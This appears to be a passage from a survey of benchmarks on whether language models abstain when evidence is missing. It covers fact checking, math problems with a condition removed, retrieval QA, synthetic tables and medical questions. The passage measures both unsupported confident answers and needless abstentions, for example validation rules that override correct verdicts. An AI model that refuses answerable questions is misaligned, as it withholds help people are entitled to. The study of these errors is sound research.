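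First, the researchers gave the system small stores that held only evidence chosen by the datasets' annotators. A single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, and it had all the annotated evidence for 33 of them.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself abstained. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the program's validation rules changed the answer to "not enough information". One rule checks for reports of what somebody said. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the rule treated "states" as a verb. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced the number of correct answers from 71 to 65.

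Some of the model's abstentions are defensible. Given a description of a film as science fiction, it answered "not enough information" on whether the film was horror, and a film can be both. As with inferred intent, the right answer depends on how much inference the annotators allow.

Pavlíček and colleagues then let the system search all of Wikipedia. For the 65 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims labelled "not enough information", the number of correct answers fell from 49 to 14. The system called 48 of the claims supported or refuted, and technical failures caused the other three errors. Some of those 48 verdicts could be right, since Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed.

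The small stores show the same pattern, and that explanation is less plausible for them. They contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these 65 claims, and the system got only one of those wrong. For the other 26, they contained sentences about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. The model could answer "not enough information" in both groups.

### Scale and reasoning in AbstentionBench

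*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more capable models are better at declining to answer. It combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false assumption or have no known answer. Others omit a necessary fact, as when a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

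A language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered recall by 24% on average. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy on answerable questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its recall either stayed about the same or fell.

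The models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded definite, correct answers and gave the models little reason to abstain. Telling the models when to abstain improved recall without greatly reducing precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate).

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not show how current reasoning models behave. GPT-5.4's uneven results on Lu and colleagues' prosecution decisions do suggest that extra reasoning can still either help or hurt.

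### Mathematics problems with one condition removed

The deletion test works cleanly in mathematics because a missing number usually cannot be inferred from the rest of the problem. In an example from the instructions for *CogMath* (2025), a test of mathematical ability, a shopper is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of high heels. One pair of heels costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together they cost $5 less than the boots. The boots therefore cost $33 + $66 + $5 = $104. Without the $5 difference, the price of the boots cannot be determined.

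In CogMath, a language model identifies the necessary conditions and removes one. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) also checked its incomplete problems by hand. TreeCut, which *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes, avoids such judgements. It builds each problem from a tree of quantities and arithmetic relations, then cuts a link on the path to the answer, so a program can confirm that the problem has become unsolvable.

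AbstentionBench used a cruder deletion for its mathematics problems. It removed everything before the final question and kept the original problems as controls. In the shoe problem, only "how many dollars are the boots?" would remain, which is closer to a bare accusation than to a case missing evidence for one element.

A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a check for this, in which a judge compares the model's explanation of why a problem is unsolvable with the correct explanation. A similar check would help with charge prediction, where Jeong and Lee found that a small model sometimes acquitted after writing that all the elements were satisfied.

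The information that remains after a deletion also matters. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) asked four small models for quantities that the problem did not give enough information to calculate. Each question added a premise that the problem did not state. In one pair, the question asked for the total in dollars and added either that Jones was born in Ohio or that Jones sold each item for $3.

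The models' answers noted that information was missing in 67% to 92% of cases with useless premises, such as the birthplace, and in 47% to 84% with usable ones, such as the price. The drop ranged from 8 to 30 percentage points. Using the premise is not necessarily a mistake, since a person who introduces a price in a question may expect the answer to use it, and Madiraju gave no instruction to rely only on the original problem.

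In another experiment, Madiraju deleted a necessary step from worked solutions and asked the models whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. However, a reader can sometimes infer a missing step from the others, just as a court can sometimes infer intent.

Adding labels did not solve the problem. When Madiraju told the smallest model to choose "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding, its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and its rejection rate on contradictory problems fell from 30% to 5%. This test used one prompt on one model, so other ways of offering the choice could work better.

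### Answers that come from memory

A question-answering model can be right even when the text it is given is insufficient, because it may have learned the answer in training. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. It calls a context sufficient if the information in it makes some answer plausible and definite, a definition that doesn't refer to the correct answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the country is almost certainly France.

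The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each context as sufficient or insufficient. On 115 difficult examples, its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. They then tested several models on questions with retrieved passages. When the context was insufficient, leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, but the models probably produced many of them from memory.

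Models also abstained less often when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop was appropriate, since many passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer, because refusing whenever the context was insufficient would have lost many correct answers. With this method, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2% to 10%. A court could not accept correct guesses in this way, because a guilty verdict requires proof.

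Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, try to detect answers from memory by swapping names instead of deleting evidence. One question asks what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage states only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The method works in four steps:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. A program replaces the names in the question and passage with invented ones, producing three new versions.
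3. The model answers each version, and the program translates any invented names in the answers back.
4. The program calculates the share of these answers that match the original one. If it is below 0.6, the system abstains.

For the Bale question, only one of the three versions also led to "winger". The score was 0.33, so the system abstained.

The table shows how often GPT-5.1 abstained on FaithEval, where every question in the test was unanswerable, and on MIRAGE, where the questions were answerable. Abstentions on MIRAGE were therefore unnecessary.

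| Method | FaithEval | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| No special method | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Instruction to abstain when appropriate | 38.7% | 5.8% |
| Sufficiency label | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% |

The sufficiency label and Twin Worlds look equally good if judged only on FaithEval. On MIRAGE, however, the sufficiency label made the model abstain on about half the questions, while Twin Worlds almost never did. The gain was much smaller on FEVER, where GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.5%.

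Nguyen and colleagues also asked people whether the evidence in 200 examples was sufficient, and the system's decisions agreed with those judgments 83.5% of the time. But swapping names would probably make little difference in the purse case, because a model has memorized nothing about Chen. A model that convicts Chen because the description sounds like theft would most likely convict a defendant with any other name.

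### A field marked NOT_SUPPLIED

Most deletion tests leave no mark where the evidence was removed. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, made the gap explicit and gave the model a way to fill it. The model received a table of five candidates and had to identify the only one who qualified. In one version of the task, a candidate qualified only if every required field was "yes", just as a guilty verdict requires every element of the crime.

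Suppose Ana has "yes" in every field, and Ben has "yes" in all but one, which is marked NOT_SUPPLIED. If the missing value is "no", only Ana qualifies. If it is "yes", both qualify and the correct answer is "not established". A program tried every permitted value of the missing field. If the values led to different correct answers, the program counted a definite answer as unsupported. It needed neither a human judge nor the true value to do this.

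The model could look up the missing field once before answering. Its instructions also stated that a missing value was unknown, not false. Qwen3-32B still gave an unsupported answer in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%). Gemma 4, an open model from Google, looked up the field every time and gave no unsupported answers.

In one response, Qwen3-32B wrote that the missing field could matter, then ruled out the candidate because it could not confirm the field as "yes". A court would treat an unproved element in much the same way. This reasoning was a mistake in Bronder's task, because ruling out one candidate meant declaring another the only one who qualified.

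Bronder then supplied the missing value for the 33 unsupported answers. Qwen3-32B withdrew all 33 when the value showed they were wrong. It kept all 33 when the value showed they were right, and also when the lookup returned no information. The model could therefore use the evidence when it was supplied, but an extra turn without evidence did not lead it to withdraw any unsupported answers.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this behaviour. In an earlier experiment, 11 of 21 unsupported answers were correct by luck, so a researcher who checked only whether answers were correct would have missed more than half of the unsupported ones.

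The failure rate is much lower than in most of the other tests, though an artificial table is hard to compare with a written case. The label made the gap easy to see, and the instructions explained what it meant. A charge prediction system could similarly list each element and write "not supplied" beside any that lacked evidence, but it would first have to identify those elements.

### When silence means "no"

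Missing evidence sometimes justifies a definite answer. If no title in a complete index of a conference's papers contains a certain phrase, no paper has such a title, but if the list is only the first 20 results of a search, the right answer is "unknown". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark built around this difference.

A "no" requires evidence that is complete and covers everything the question asks about. A complete index of the main track would not be enough for a question about the whole conference. The synthetic part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs, each with two versions that share the same question and listed facts and differ only in coverage. The researchers measured how often a model answers "no" when it should answer "unknown", how often it makes the opposite error, and how often it gets both versions in a pair right.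 The last measure is similar to Wang and colleagues' pairwise safe repair.

Models from three families often recognised a complete source, even when the text did not explicitly call it complete. They did worse with partial sources, which they often treated as complete. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Tests on real conference proceedings and drug labels showed a similar weakness with partial sources, although its size varied.

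The objection about silence in a court's own summary depends on the same distinction. The results of Min and colleagues suggest that a language model will not reliably infer whether a description is the complete record of the evidence. Researchers who want a model to treat a gap as missing proof should therefore tell it that the description is complete.

### Diagnosis from incomplete information

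Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, looked for it in five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Their first test used multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They removed the correct option from half the questions and allowed the models to abstain. When the correct option was missing from questions in MedQA, a collection based on American licensing exams, the models chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the range to 29% to 65%.

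| Model | Wrong option chosen, ordinary prompt | Wrong option chosen, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Grok 3 improved most, but it also lost accuracy on the intact questions. The other four models lost only about one percentage point on average across MedQA and a second set of exam questions. The test measures whether a model will reject every answer offered. It does not quite delete evidence, because the patient description was complete.

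The researchers' second test, which is closer to an incomplete case history, used patients' questions that physicians had judged to need more context. When nothing suggested an emergency, the models gave inappropriately specific advice in 73% to 96% of cases. In one case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors but gave almost no background, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice.

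When incomplete questions did contain signs of an emergency, the rate was only 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues suggest that models respond more readily to explicit signs of danger than to missing information. Similarly, the fine-tuned charge models acquitted when they found a sign of innocence but convicted when an element merely lacked proof. In both fields, a model can appear careful because it has learned to recognise certain signs.

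The researchers also included questions with enough context for a direct answer. The models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere for only 3.5% of these questions with either prompt. Other language models scored the responses in this second test, so the exact rates are less certain than those for the exam questions.

Older models also did badly on MediQ, a set of medical questions in AbstentionBench, where recall was close to zero.

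### Who decides, and which errors count

These tests differ in how they establish that evidence is insufficient. They also differ in whether they include cases with enough evidence, which are needed to detect when a model abstains unnecessarily.

| Test | What establishes that evidence is insufficient | Are there cases with enough evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| SufficientFacts | Three annotators | Yes, including shortened ones |
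| Pavlíček and colleagues | The datasets' annotators | Yes |
| AbstentionBench | Existing labels, or removal of the context | Yes |
| Sufficient context | A language model | Yes |
| Twin Worlds | Existing labels | Yes, but not in FaithEval |
| NOT_SUPPLIED | A program that tries every value | In one experiment |
| CROWN-QA | The way the researchers built each pair | Yes |
| Handler and colleagues | Removal of the correct option, or physicians | Yes |

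Exact methods work best on artificial problems. A program can try every value of a missing field, but it can't list every possible reason Chen left the bus with a purse. Criminal cases probably require human judgement, which was used for both SufficientFacts and Wang and colleagues' four versions of each case. SufficientFacts has the advantage of reporting which texts people still found sufficient after an automatic deletion, whereas the legal benchmark discards cases that did not turn out as intended.

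The measure of needless abstention also matters. AbstentionBench reports precision, the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, which depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of questions at random. With 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, its precision is 40/80, or 50%. With 100 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions, its precision rises to 400/440, or 91%, although the model is no better at telling them apart. In both cases it abstains on 40% of the answerable questions, and this rate is the closest equivalent of the false not-guilty rate in charge prediction.
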